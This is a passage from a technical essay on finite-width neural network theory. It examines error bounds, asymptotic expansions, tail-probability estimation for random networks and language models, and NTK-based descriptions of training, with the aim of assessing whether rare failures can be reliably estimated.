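With four hidden layers of width 256, this bound is 10.9. No Kolmogorov distance can exceed 1, so the bound is true and carries no information. It drops below 1 only when the width is about 7,600 times the depth, and below 0.01 when the width is about 76 million times the depth. The first correction puts the actual distance at about 0.34L/n, or 0.005 for this network, some 2,000 times smaller than the bound. (Shrinking the input changes the shape of neither distribution and lowers the 87 to about 60, which doesn't rescue the bound.)

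Celli's general theorem also covers non-Gaussian weights and any nonlinear function with bounded slope, but its constant exceeds 10³⁰ even for one hidden layer. The theorem allows depth to grow with the width n only about as fast as the cube root of log₂ n, which rises from 2 at width 256 to 2.7 at width one million. With d inputs, the bound contains the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix raised to the power −2d. For two nearly parallel inputs with a smallest eigenvalue of 0.01, this factor alone is 10⁸. Celli notes that longer calculations would give much sharper constants, and that the aim was to show how a network's settings affect convergence.

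| Source | Distance | Inputs | Rate | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basteri and Trevisan | Wasserstein-2 | Finite set | 1/√n | Can grow exponentially with depth |
| Favaro and colleagues | Total variation, Wasserstein-1 | One | 1/n | Not given |
| Favaro and colleagues | Convex | Finite set | 1/√n | Not given |
| Favaro and colleagues | Wasserstein-2 | Whole region | n^(−1/8) | Not given |
| Trevisan | Wasserstein | Finite set | 1/n | Not given |
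| Celli | Kolmogorov | One (ReLU) | √(L/n) | About 87 |

Every row concerns an ensemble average, so the second premise would still be open even if the constants were small. The inequalities also measure the distance to the plain Gaussian, so they do not cover Roberts and Yaida's claim, which is about the error that remains after the 1/n correction.

### Series whose terms shrink and then grow

Expansions around a Gaussian often do not converge. If the constants cannot be determined, we therefore cannot rely on adding corrections until they become negligible, as we could with a convergent series.

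The terms of an expansion can shrink at first and then grow. One example is the average of exp(−gx⁴) over a standard Gaussian x, which is 0.974049 at g = 0.01. Expanding the exponential in powers of g gives a series whose k-th term is (−g)ᵏ E(x⁴ᵏ)/k!. The Gaussian moments E(x⁴ᵏ) start at 3, 105 and 10,395, and eventually grow faster than gᵏ/k! shrinks. The first term is −0.03 and the second is +0.00525. The magnitude falls to its minimum of 0.00042 at the seventh term, then rises to 0.00088 at the tenth and 3.3 at the twentieth.

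| Last term kept | Sum | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97000 | 0.0040 |
| 2 | 0.97525 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 0.97436 | 0.00031 |
| 6 | 0.97426 | 0.00021 |
| 8 | 0.97431 | 0.00026 |
| 10 | 0.97458 | 0.00053 |
| 15 | 0.95849 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 3.45 | 2.5 |

Mathematicians call such a series asymptotic. With a fixed number of terms, the error vanishes as g shrinks, but if we keep adding terms at a fixed g, the error falls to a minimum and then grows without limit. The series cannot converge because a power series that converges for small positive g also converges for small negative g, where this integral is infinite.

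In this analogy, g corresponds to 1/n. Each term is roughly 16gk times the one before it, so the terms shrink until k is about 1/(16g). At g = 0.001, they shrink for about sixty terms. At g = 0.1, the second term is already larger than the first.

A divergent series can still have a rigorous error bound. For any y ≥ 0, truncating the series for e^(−y) leaves an error no larger than the first omitted term. Averaging over x preserves this bound, so stopping after the sixth term leaves an error of at most 0.00042, about twice the actual error. Anyone can compute the bound in advance for any g and any number of terms. A network expansion would need a bound of this kind, whether or not it converges.

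### Whether network expansions converge

Hanin's theorem bounds each cumulant separately, with a constant that may grow with the order of the cumulant, so it does not settle whether the error of a truncated expansion is known. For one input and one hidden ReLU layer, we can work out the answer by hand, and it depends on which quantity is being approximated.

Any fixed moment of the output is a finite sum of powers of 1/n, so the question does not arise. Now take the average of cos(tz), where z is the output, scaled to have variance 1, and t is a fixed frequency. Its exact value is

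[½ + ½(1 + 2t²/n)^(−1/2)]ⁿ,

and the expansion of this expression in powers of 1/n converges only if n is greater than 2t². At width 256 that allows frequencies up to about 11. The probability that z exceeds a threshold combines cosines of all frequencies, and no width is large enough for every one of them. We should therefore expect its series to be asymptotic, like that of the toy integral.

Even a convergent series can have the wrong sum. In this network, all n hidden neurons are inactive with probability 2^(−n), and the output is then exactly zero. This probability falls faster than any power of 1/n, so every coefficient of its expansion in powers of 1/n is zero, and the series sums to zero instead of 2^(−n). The error is about 10^(−77) at width 256, which is harmless, but 0.4% at width 8.

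### When a higher order makes the estimate worse

In cumulant propagation too, raising the truncation order K can make the estimate worse for narrow networks. The error bound that Wu and colleagues conjectured, c_K(L/n)ᴷ, suggests why. Going from K to K + 1 multiplies this bound by (L/n)(c_{K+1}/c_K), which lowers it only if the width n exceeds L(c_{K+1}/c_K). If c_{K+1}/c_K rises with K, as it does in the toy integral, then each network has a best order, which is lower for narrower or deeper networks. Wu and colleagues do not give the constants, so a user has to find the best order by trial, which requires knowing the right answer for some networks.

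K = 4 performed poorly against sampling at eight layers, but this is weaker evidence, because an estimate can improve with K and still not improve enough to justify the extra computation. In the contest, third cumulants helped far less in deep networks than in shallow ones, which is consistent with the best order falling as depth increases. These results don't prove that the underlying series is asymptotic, since K never went above 4.

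### What the theorems promise

Wu and colleagues' two theorems also give only the order of the error. For each permitted target error, there are a constant and a width such that the error limit holds at all larger widths. Both numbers may depend on the depth, the nonlinear functions and the target.

The algorithm would still satisfy both theorems if it were changed to return zero for every network narrower than a trillion neurons. This is why the Alignment Research Center disclaims any guarantee at a particular width.

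### From an estimate to a certificate

To certify its estimates, an algorithm would have to return each one with a proven upper bound on its error for the specific network. This requires bounding both the terms the algorithm drops at each layer and how much later layers can magnify the resulting error.

An upper limit on how much the layers magnify an error in the estimated means is easy to compute but far too loose. A ReLU does not enlarge the error, and a weight matrix enlarges it by at most the matrix's operator norm, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. This norm is about 2.8 for a large n × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 2/n. The limit is therefore about 4,000-fold over eight layers and 3 × 10¹⁴-fold over 32, whereas at criticality a typical small error in the means stays close to its original size. A useful certificate would have to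 show that the error does not point in one of the few directions that the matrices stretch most.

The second-order Poincaré inequality is one possible starting point for bounding the dropped terms. It uses the first and second derivatives of a smooth function of Gaussian variables to bound the function's distance from a Gaussian. According to Celli, earlier work applied it to networks with one hidden layer. In that work the Gaussian variables were the weights. The inequality also applies to Gaussian inputs with the weights fixed, which is the case a certificate needs. But the ReLU has no second derivative at zero, and a proof would have to bound the derivatives through all the layers without using operator norms.

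Existing verification tools compute proven bounds for individual networks, but only over small regions around given inputs. An average over Gaussian inputs, however, includes inputs of every size and direction.

We can bound the error statistically, to a precision of order 1/√N, by running the network on N fresh inputs and comparing the sample average with the estimate. But confirming a normalized mean squared error of one in a million takes about a million inputs, and the sample average over that many inputs would be equally accurate by itself.

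Calibrating on other networks spreads that computation over many uses. Suppose we draw m random networks and measure the estimator's error on each. If we draw one more network in the same way, its error is the largest of all m + 1 with probability 1/(m + 1). The largest error among the first m is therefore an upper limit for the new network's error with probability m/(m + 1), which is 5/6 for the five draws Wu and colleagues used and 99% for 99 draws.

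This argument needs no unknown constants and applies at the exact width and depth of interest, not only in the limit of large width. For random networks, it meets the third premise better than any of the theorems do, but a trained network is no longer a draw from the random distribution that the argument assumes.

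## Rare events and the tails of the distribution

An estimate of a rare event's probability needs an error that is small compared with that probability. Expansions around a Gaussian do badly here because the terms they drop grow relative to the Gaussian term further out in the tail. An expansion can match a histogram almost perfectly and still misestimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a large factor.

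### The first correction in the tail

Take an output z with mean 0, variance 1, a symmetric distribution and excess kurtosis κ. To first order, its density is the Gaussian density φ(z) multiplied by 1 + (κ/24)(z⁴ − 6z² + 3). Adding up the density above a threshold t gives the Edgeworth correction to a tail probability:

P(z > t) ≈ Q(t) + (κ/24)(t³ − 3t) φ(t),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds t.

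A random ReLU network has an excess kurtosis of 0.1 at a depth-to-width ratio of only about 0.007, as with one hidden layer of 150 neurons. For that network, we can also calculate the actual tail to within about 1% from the exact formula for the average of exp(θz).

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Gaussian | With first correction | Correction ÷ Gaussian | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.68 × 10⁻³ | 0.25 | 1.67 × 10⁻³ |
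| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.92 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

At 3 standard deviations, the finite-width correction adds 25% to the Gaussian probability, and the result is almost exactly right. At 5, the correction is 2.4 times the Gaussian probability, but the corrected probability is still a third too low. At 6, the actual probability is 21 times the Gaussian value and 3.5 times the corrected value. None of this is visible in the bulk of the distribution, because the correction never changes the probability of exceeding a threshold by more than 0.0023.

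If the excess kurtosis is −0.1 instead, the estimate at 5 standard deviations is −3.9 × 10⁻⁷, and the estimate is negative for every threshold above about 4.1. Averaging over Gaussian weights gives a mixture of Gaussians centered at zero, which never has negative excess kurtosis. For one network over random inputs, the excess kurtosis can have either sign.

For large t, Q(t) is close to φ(t)/t, so the ratio of the correction to the Gaussian term is close to κt⁴/24. The expansion fails once this ratio nears one. With κ = 0.1, the ratio reaches one at about 3.9 standard deviations, where a Gaussian has a tail probability of about one in 24,000. Since κ shrinks as 1/n, this threshold grows only as the fourth root of the width, so doubling the threshold requires a network 16 times as wide. To keep the ratio below 0.1 for an event with a probability of one in a billion, a network with four hidden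 layers would need about 32,000 neurons in each layer.

The t⁴ comes from the random variance S in the mixture of Gaussians. Given S, the tail falls roughly as exp(−t²/2S). If S exceeds its mean by a fraction δ, the exponent rises by about t²δ/2. In the example network, δ typically has magnitude 0.18, so at 5 standard deviations a typical upward fluctuation multiplies the tail probability by nearly ten. The expansion replaces this factor, exp(t²δ/2), with the first terms of its power series. The δ term averages to zero, so the leading correction comes from the δ² term, which averages to κt⁴/24.

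A single network can also have a skewed output. If the output again has variance 1, its third cumulant γ adds (γ/6)(t² − 1)φ(t) to the tail probability, about γt³/6 times the Gaussian term.

### Why distance bounds do not help

The inequalities of the previous section limit the difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. Suppose this difference is at most d, and the Gaussian probability of the event is p. The actual probability then lies between 0 and p + d. If p is far smaller than d, we know only that the actual probability is at most about d.

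The same bound cannot give a stronger guarantee. Suppose a Gaussian output is replaced, with probability d, by the value 100. The total variation distance from the original Gaussian is at most d, but the new output exceeds 99 with probability at least d.

For four hidden layers of width 256, the first correction suggests a Kolmogorov distance of about 0.005. Even if someone proved that figure, it would only show that a given output exceeds a high threshold in less than about 0.5% of cases. By the rule of three, 600 trials without a failure give the same bound. To cover one-in-a-billion events, the distance has to be below one in a billion, which at a rate of 1/n takes more than a billion neurons per layer.

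Wasserstein distances have the same weakness in a milder form. If the Wasserstein-2 distance between the network's output distribution and its approximation is d, the network's probability of exceeding t + r is at most Q(t) + d²/r² for any r > 0, where Q(t) is the approximation's probability of exceeding t. With d = 0.01 and r = 1, the bound allows a failure rate of one in ten thousand however high the threshold t is.

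### Tails over random weights

Nearly all direct results about the tails describe random weights with the input fixed. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, proved that the tails get heavier with depth. (In Bayesian work, the random weights represent beliefs held before seeing data.) For Gaussian weights and a nonlinear function that grows linearly in at least one direction, as the ReLU does, the probability that a neuron in layer ℓ exceeds x in magnitude falls roughly as exp(−x^(2/ℓ)), up to a rescaling of x. The first layer has a Gaussian tail, the second an exponential one, and later layers have tails heavier than exponential. This happens because a value in layer ℓ is built from products of ℓ weights, and a product becomes x times larger if each weight grows by a factor of only x^(1/ℓ). Bounded functions such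 as the hyperbolic tangent don't have this effect, because a sum of bounded activations with Gaussian weights keeps a Gaussian tail.

*Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) illustrates the theorem with a simulated 100-layer network in which the tails visibly thicken from layer to layer. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021) described the shape of these tails more accurately in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*.

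These theorems hold at any width, but they describe the shape of the tail far out and don't give the probability at 5 or 6 standard deviations. In the network with 150 hidden neurons, the output is in the second layer, and the tail of its distribution eventually falls as exp(−8.7x). Even at 12 standard deviations, where the probability is of order 10⁻²¹, the decay rate is only about two thirds of its final value. In wider networks, the tail reaches its final shape even further out.

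*Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) expresses the full output distribution of ReLU networks in terms of Meijer-G functions, a family of special functions that includes the densities of products of independent random factors. The paper recovers the Gaussian limit, finds other limits when depth and width grow together, and describes the heavy tails at any width.

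Exact results like this can lead to proven bounds. For one input, every moment of a random ReLU network's output z is a known product over the layers, and by Markov's inequality the probability that |z| exceeds t is at most E(z²ᵏ)/t²ᵏ for any k. With four hidden layers of width 256 and a threshold of 5 standard deviations, the best choice is k = 8, which gives an upper bound of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ on the probability that z exceeds the threshold on the positive side. The actual probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁶. The bound is therefore within a factor of ten at a threshold where the Edgeworth formula has already failed, but it applies only to the ensemble average.

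Large-deviation theory studies how the probability of an atypical result falls as a system grows. For a network of large width n, the probability that the output is about x√n, far beyond its usual size, falls roughly as exp(−nI(x)), where the theory provides the rate function I. *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* (2026) proves a large-deviation principle of this kind for fully connected networks with Gaussian weights. It covers the outputs for all inputs in a bounded region at once, whereas earlier work on the ReLU covered a finite set of inputs. *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks* (2026) extends the theory to convolutional networks, for random weights and for weights conditioned on data.

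A rate function determines the exponent of a tail probability but not the factor multiplying the exponential. For the network with 150 hidden neurons at 5 standard deviations, the exponent is −10.8 (a Gaussian's is −12.5), and exp(−10.8) is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The actual probability is 15 times smaller. In this simple case, the exponential is a proven upper bound at any width. In general, a large-deviation principle describes the infinite-width limit and leaves the same constants unspecified as the theorems discussed earlier.

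### Tails over random inputs

These heavy tails do not carry over to a single network with Gaussian inputs. Once the weights are fixed, a ReLU network's output changes by at most a constant Λ times the change in its input. By a standard result about Gaussian variables, the probability that the output exceeds its mean by t is then at most exp(−t²/2Λ²). So the tail is no heavier than some Gaussian's, however deep the network is. The ensemble's heavy tails come from rare draws of unusually large weights, which anyone who has the weights can check for.

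This bound is proven for one network, but the value of Λ we can easily compute is much too large for the bound to be useful. Multiplying the operator norms for four hidden layers gives a Λ of about 90. With that value, the bound falls below one in a million only at about 470 above the mean, although the output's standard deviation is about 0.8.

### A threshold experiment on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on rare events. They took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function, which is 1 if the preactivation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Its average over Gaussian inputs is the probability of crossing the threshold. They ran the factorized algorithm at truncation order K = 3 on 205 random seeds and sorted the seeds by true probability into seven groups, each spanning a factor of ten. Within each group, they divided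 the root mean squared error by the root mean squared probability.

The main comparison was with sampling N = 5,695 inputs, which takes a similar number of operations to cumulant propagation. Sampling estimates an event of probability p with a relative error of about 1/√(Np). When p is below 1/N, this error exceeds 100%, so always estimating zero would be more accurate. At probabilities 100 times below 1/N, or about one in 570,000, sampling has a relative error of about 1,000%, while the error of cumulant propagation was under 30%. Cumulant propagation remained the best method until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below 1/N, or about one in 57 million. At the smallest probabilities, no method was much more accurate than always estimating zero.

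Two of the other baselines help explain the result. One estimated each preactivation's mean and variance by sampling and assumed a Gaussian tail. It did better than answering zero but worse than propagation. Calculating the mean and variance from the weights rather than by sampling made little difference, so most of this baseline's error came from the missing higher cumulants. The other baseline also sampled the third cumulant, and came second. With 5,695 inputs, a sampled skewness has a standard error of about 0.03. By the skewness formula above, an error of that size alone shifts the estimated tail probability at 5 standard deviations by about two thirds of the Gaussian value.

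The rule κt⁴/24 would have predicted failure at a lower threshold. After three ReLU layers of width 256, the ensemble's excess kurtosis is about 0.18, which puts the breakdown at 3.4 standard deviations, or one in 3,000. The algorithm fails later partly because it expands around each neuron's own mean and variance. A threshold of 3 may be two standard deviations away for one neuron and five for another, and the algorithm calculates these distances accurately from the weights. Each neuron's distribution around its own mean is also somewhat closer to Gaussian than the ensemble's. With one hidden layer, an output's excess kurtosis over inputs averages about 10/n, compared with 15/n over random weights. K = 3 also includes the third cumulants and, through the one extra number it tracks, the typical size of the fourth. The terms it omits are smaller but still grow with the threshold, so the algorithm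 still breaks down at a higher threshold.

The 30% error is an average over networks, so the error for a single network can be much larger. With about 29 seeds in a group, one seed could have an error of 160% of the group's typical probability without raising the average above 30%, if the estimates for the others were nearly exact. The measure is also lenient toward underestimates, because an estimate of zero counts as a 100% error, the same as an estimate of twice the true probability. For safety, a missed failure is usually worse than a false alarm. The groups are also defined by the true probability, which a user doesn't know. Someone who gets an estimate of 10⁻⁷ can't tell whether the network belongs to the group around 10⁻⁷ or to the group around 10⁻⁵ and the estimate is far too low.

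Wu and colleagues' theorems don't fill this gap, because they cover polynomial nonlinear functions rather than thresholds and bound the absolute error. For an error as small as p, the faster algorithm's guaranteed running time is of order n/p². Sampling needs only about n²/p, because a rare event has a variance of about p rather than 1. When p is below 1/n, the guaranteed running time is therefore longer than sampling's, even though the algorithm did much better than sampling in the experiment.

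### Rare outputs of trained language models

Experiments on trained networks have so far used simpler methods, which extrapolate from sampled activations instead of calculating cumulants from the weights. Wu and Hilton (2024) set up the standard test in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task was to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. They used three small transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers and 512 numbers per token, trained on web text and code. Inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random Spanish tokens, with each token drawn independently.

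Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs per distribution, and chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then weights each input by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. One version adjusted each token position separately, and the other took a random walk through whole inputs. The other two extrapolated from activations. The simpler one fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), split each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined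 parts from different inputs. If the parts are independent, 65,000 activations yield about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

Importance sampling outperformed QLD on average, and the Gaussian fit was barely better than giving every token the same constant. In a later talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explained that a Gaussian fitted to the body of the distribution had not captured the tails, and that this failure led to QLD. More samples improved QLD only up to a point, which indicates that its two parts are not independent.

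Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash, finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but estimating that output's probability is easy.

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu reran the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and got a different ranking. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they had adjusted each method's estimates before scoring, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu used a loss that stays finite at zero, scored the estimates without adjustment, and fixed a bug in the QLD code. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and its advantage disappeared. The losses below are averages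 over the eight distributions for the models with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Lower is better, and the two columns use different scales.

| Method | Adjusted estimates (2024) | Unadjusted estimates (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 / 2.59 / 2.62 | – |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 / 2.50 / 2.48 | – |
| QLD | 1.70 / 2.09 / 2.16 | 67 / 54 / 47 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 / 1.70 / 1.92 | 225 / 443 / 707 |
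| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 / 1.65 / 1.48 | 456 / 453 / 380 |
| Multilevel splitting | – | 17 / 51 / 28 |

The last row is Parulekar and Liu's own method. It fits a distribution to the final activations, draws 2,000 points from the sampled activations, and keeps the roughly 40% that come closest to producing the target token. It then copies those points, moves them at random under the fitted distribution, and repeats the selection with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round, so an estimate of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds. The method needs 300 to 400 times as much computing time as QLD.

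Under the new loss (right-hand column), an estimate that is too high or too low by a factor of m has a loss of about 2√m + 2/√m − 4. A loss of 17 therefore corresponds to being wrong by a factor of about 110 on every token, and a loss of 51 to a factor of about 750. The worst tokens dominate these averages, so typical errors are smaller, but even the best method is sometimes wrong by several orders of magnitude.

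The best method also depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. QLD tends to overestimate, particularly for the rarest tokens, while the splitting method's estimates are centered closer to the true values but vary more. On a loss that penalizes underestimates heavily, QLD beat splitting on all three models. On the smallest model, QLD's loss was 7.9 and splitting's was 670. Some of the scatter for the rarest tokens comes from the reference values, since an event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 2³² inputs. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer beat QLD in every case on the balanced loss.

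Parulekar and Liu also varied the distribution fitted to the activations, using the two-layer model with hexadecimal inputs and 12 target tokens. With a Gaussian, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low. With Student-t distributions, whose tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease, the share was 50% at 10 degrees of freedom, 8% at 5 and zero at 3. On two other input distributions, the choice made little difference. For the same trained model, the error from assuming a Gaussian tail can therefore be small on one set of inputs and three orders of magnitude on another. Accordingly, they describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and not as certified bounds.

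## How the expansion treats training

The calculations so far assume that the weights are drawn at random, but the fifth premise requires the calculations to hold after training too. To extend them, Roberts and Yaida follow gradient descent from its random start and express the trained network's output in terms of quantities at initialization, whose statistics the 1/n expansion can provide.

### Training with a fixed kernel

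Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, and train it on inputs x₁, …, x_P with targets y₁, …, y_P and the squared-error loss ½ Σₐ (f(xₐ) − yₐ)². A gradient step changes each weight θ by −η times the derivative of the loss, where η is the learning rate. To first order in η, the output for any input x changes by

−η Σₐ H(x, xₐ)(f(xₐ) − yₐ), with H(x, x′) = Σ_θ (∂f(x)/∂θ)(∂f(x′)/∂θ).

H is the NTK. It is large for two inputs when their outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, so correcting the error on one also changes the output for the other.

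The smallest useful example is a linear network with one hidden layer whose only input is the number 1. Its output is f = (1/√n) Σⱼ wⱼuⱼ, where the hidden weights uⱼ and the output weights wⱼ start as standard Gaussians. The factor 1/√n in front of the sum is the NTK parametrization. The kernel is a single number, H = (1/n) Σⱼ (uⱼ² + wⱼ²), which is close to 2 in a wide network. If the output has an error ε, one gradient descent step with learning rate η changes uⱼ by −ηεwⱼ/√n. Each hidden weight therefore moves by an amount of order 1/√n, but all n changes push the output in the same direction, so their total effect does not shrink with the width. This is why the network can still learn at infinite width, where its hidden features do not change.

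The kernel then stands still too, as *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains in its review of this limit. Every step multiplies the list of training errors by the same matrix, 1 − ηH, so the output follows a linear equation. If η is small enough for the errors to die away, training ends at

f*(x) = f₀(x) − Σₐᵦ H(x, xₐ)(H⁻¹)ₐᵦ (f₀(xᵦ) − yᵦ),

where f₀ is the output at initialization and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the kernel's matrix on the training inputs. Statisticians know this as kernel regression, which fits the training targets using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The learning rate has dropped out of the result, and any other algorithm that reaches zero training error by moving along the same gradients ends at the same function.

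What a real network learns depends on the training algorithm, and its features change during training. Real networks can also outperform the infinite-width limit. *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (2019) cites simple functions that finite networks learn efficiently but regression with the limiting kernel does not.

### A kernel that moves

In the linear example we can calculate exactly what finite width adds. One step changes the output and the kernel by

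Δf = −ηHε + η²ε²f/n and ΔH = −4ηεf/n + η²ε²H/n.

For very small steps, these equations keep H² − 4f²/n constant. If the output starts at 0, the kernel starts at 2, and the target is 1, the kernel ends at 2√(1 + 1/n), an increase of 0.2% at width 256. The kernel varies much more between random draws, by about 6% of its mean at this width, so an accurate prediction for one network has to start from that network's own kernel.

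In a general network, the kernel's change during training depends on its derivative, whose change depends on a second derivative, and so on without end. Roberts and Yaida find that at large width, to order 1/n, they need only the output and its first three derivatives with respect to the weights, taken at initialization. The first derivatives make up the NTK. The second and third enter through the dNTK, which describes how the kernel changes, and the ddNTKs, which describe how the dNTK changes. In deep networks, the effect of both on the trained output is of order L/n relative to the infinite-width result, which is the order at which feature learning appears. When depth and width are comparable, the kernel's change does not become negligible however large the network is. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) credits Hanin and Nica with first showing that the NTK of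 a deep ReLU network can be random and change during training in this case.

The solution proceeds in three stages:

1. Hold the kernel at its initial value for this network and solve the linear equation. The training errors shrink exponentially.
2. Put those shrinking errors into the equations for the dNTK and the kernel, which gives the movement of both at every step.
3. Treat the kernel's movement as a small extra force on the output, and add up its effect over all steps.

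The trained output is then the kernel regression formula with the network's own initial kernel, plus terms that multiply the dNTK by pairs of initial errors and terms that multiply the ddNTKs by triples of them. The full expression takes up most of a page.

The coefficients of the added terms depend on the training algorithm. Roberts and Yaida consider training in two steps as an alternative to gradient descent. A large first step uses the inverse kernel to cut the training error from order 1 to order 1/n, and a small second step cuts it to order 1/n². Both methods fit the training data equally well to this accuracy, but their predictions on new inputs differ by order 1/n. Roberts and Yaida conjecture that any algorithm that minimizes squared error leads to the same formula with different coefficients.

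Unlike most results of the effective theory, the formula applies to a particular network, because the initial output, the kernel and its derivatives are those of one draw of the weights. It therefore has the form the second premise requires. But using it requires the initial weights, the training data and the training algorithm, whereas cumulant propagation requires only the current weights.

### What the formula assumes

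The derivation uses plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate η, and each step uses the whole training set. η times the largest eigenvalue of H must stay below 2, or the errors of the first stage grow instead of shrinking. Training minimizes the squared error and continues until the error reaches zero. Language models and most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss instead, for which Roberts and Yaida expect a similar formula.

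They work out the details for MLPs. The activation function has to be smooth because the formula contains its higher derivatives. This excludes the ReLU. Yaida (2022) acknowledges this in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, and adds that smooth relatives such as the GELU perform just as well in practice.

The kernel's matrix on the training inputs must be invertible, so no two training inputs can be identical. Larger training sets also require more calculation, since a ddNTK has an entry for every combination of four inputs, or a trillion entries for 1,000 training examples. Roberts and Yaida's estimate of the remaining error depends only on the network's depth L and width n. For 10 layers of 100 neurons, the estimate is (L/n)², or 1%, although the fourth moment of a random ReLU network has a much larger error at that ratio.

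### The dispute over parametrizations

In the 2022 discussion under jylin04's LessWrong post, a commenter objected that the NTK parametrization is a poor way to scale a network. As the width grows, the layers before the last one receive smaller and smaller updates, until training adjusts little more than the output layer. Under the maximal update parametrization, these layers keep learning at any width, and a developer can tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. The commenter argued that if adding neurons makes a network worse, someone has scaled it incorrectly, so the book's results would apply only to people who scale their networks badly.

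Roberts and Yaida replied that they wanted to describe what practitioners do, and that the NTK parametrization is close to common practice. They called it a misconception that such networks cannot learn features. The networks do learn features at finite width, and still do in the limit of infinite size if depth grows in proportion to width. In turn, Roberts and Yaida objected that the theory is strongly coupled under maximal update parametrization, so every term of the hierarchy matters and the hierarchy cannot be truncated. They argued that someone who cares about safety would therefore give up the tools that make the trained network predictable by using it.

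The commenter also objects that the theory works best for networks that learn the least. Roberts and Yaida answer that practical networks work well at small depth-to-width ratios, but this helps only if those networks use something like the NTK parametrization.

Yaida's paper, which appeared shortly afterwards, connects the two positions. It describes a family of parametrizations with one setting s between 0 and 1. Compared with the NTK parametrization, the variance of the initial output weights is smaller by a factor nˢ, and so is their own learning rate, while the overall learning rate is larger by nˢ. The hidden layers therefore move more. The strength of feature learning becomes L/n^(1−s), and the expansion works only if this number is small:

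| s | Parametrization | Strength of feature learning | With 16 layers of width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | NTK | L/n | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | Intermediate | L/√n | 0.5 |
| 1 | Maximal update | L | 16 |

For any s below 1, widening the network at fixed depth eventually freezes the features. They keep changing if the depth grows as n^(1−s), and even then the expansion applies as long as the number in the third column stays small. Yaida doubted that a single choice of s would be best for every problem. (Greg Yang, who developed maximal update parametrization with Edward Hu, pointed out that their earlier paper already contained the same family.)

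Yaida wrote in 2022 that practitioners did not systematically follow either scaling. The usual choice was the standard parametrization, which gives every weight the same learning rate. By 2025 some developers of large models had moved toward maximal update parametrization. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi used a customized version to train its Falcon-H1 language models. Meta described a method for Llama 4 that sets each layer's learning rate and initial scale so that the settings carry over between model sizes, which is also the practical purpose of maximal update parametrization. The developers of the strongest models of 2026 publish too little about their training to show which scaling they use. The claim that the NTK setting is close to practice was reasonable in 2022 but is weaker now.

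### Expanding around a limit that learns features

Strong coupling rules out an expansion around a fixed kernel, but we can still expand around the infinite-width limit in which features change. In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) do this for the mean-field parametrization, which is equivalent to maximal update parametrization. They divide the output by γn instead of √n, where γ sets the strength of feature learning, and adjust the learning rate to match.

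In the linear example, the equations for Δf and ΔH keep their form, with γ² in place of 1/n. For a target of 1, the kernel ends at 2√(1 + γ²). With γ = 1, it grows by 41% at every width. Setting γ to 1/√n recovers the NTK parametrization, where the kernel grows by 0.2% at width 256.

At infinite width, each neuron in a layer behaves like an independent draw from the same random process over training. Averages over neurons, such as the kernels, then follow deterministic equations, known as dynamical mean-field theory. At finite width n, these averages vary by an amount of order 1/√n between initializations. Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate the covariance of these variations at all training times. Their calculation combines how much each kernel would vary by itself with how a change in one kernel affects later layers and the training errors, and how the changed errors then affect the kernels.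 Their earlier work left out this effect of the errors on the kernels. The resulting expansion in 1/n requires no assumption about the strength of feature learning.

They tested it first on small problems. They trained 500 networks, each with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons and almost fixed features, on 10 random points. The theory accurately predicted how the variance of the training error across these networks rose and fell. They also trained 1,000 networks with 256 hyperbolic-tangent neurons on a single point. The mean kernel and the mean prediction for a new input stayed close to the infinite-width curves, and the variances matched the theory well. The variance of the training error vanished once the networks had fitted the point, but the variance of the prediction for the new input settled at a nonzero level, which was lower in networks with stronger feature learning.

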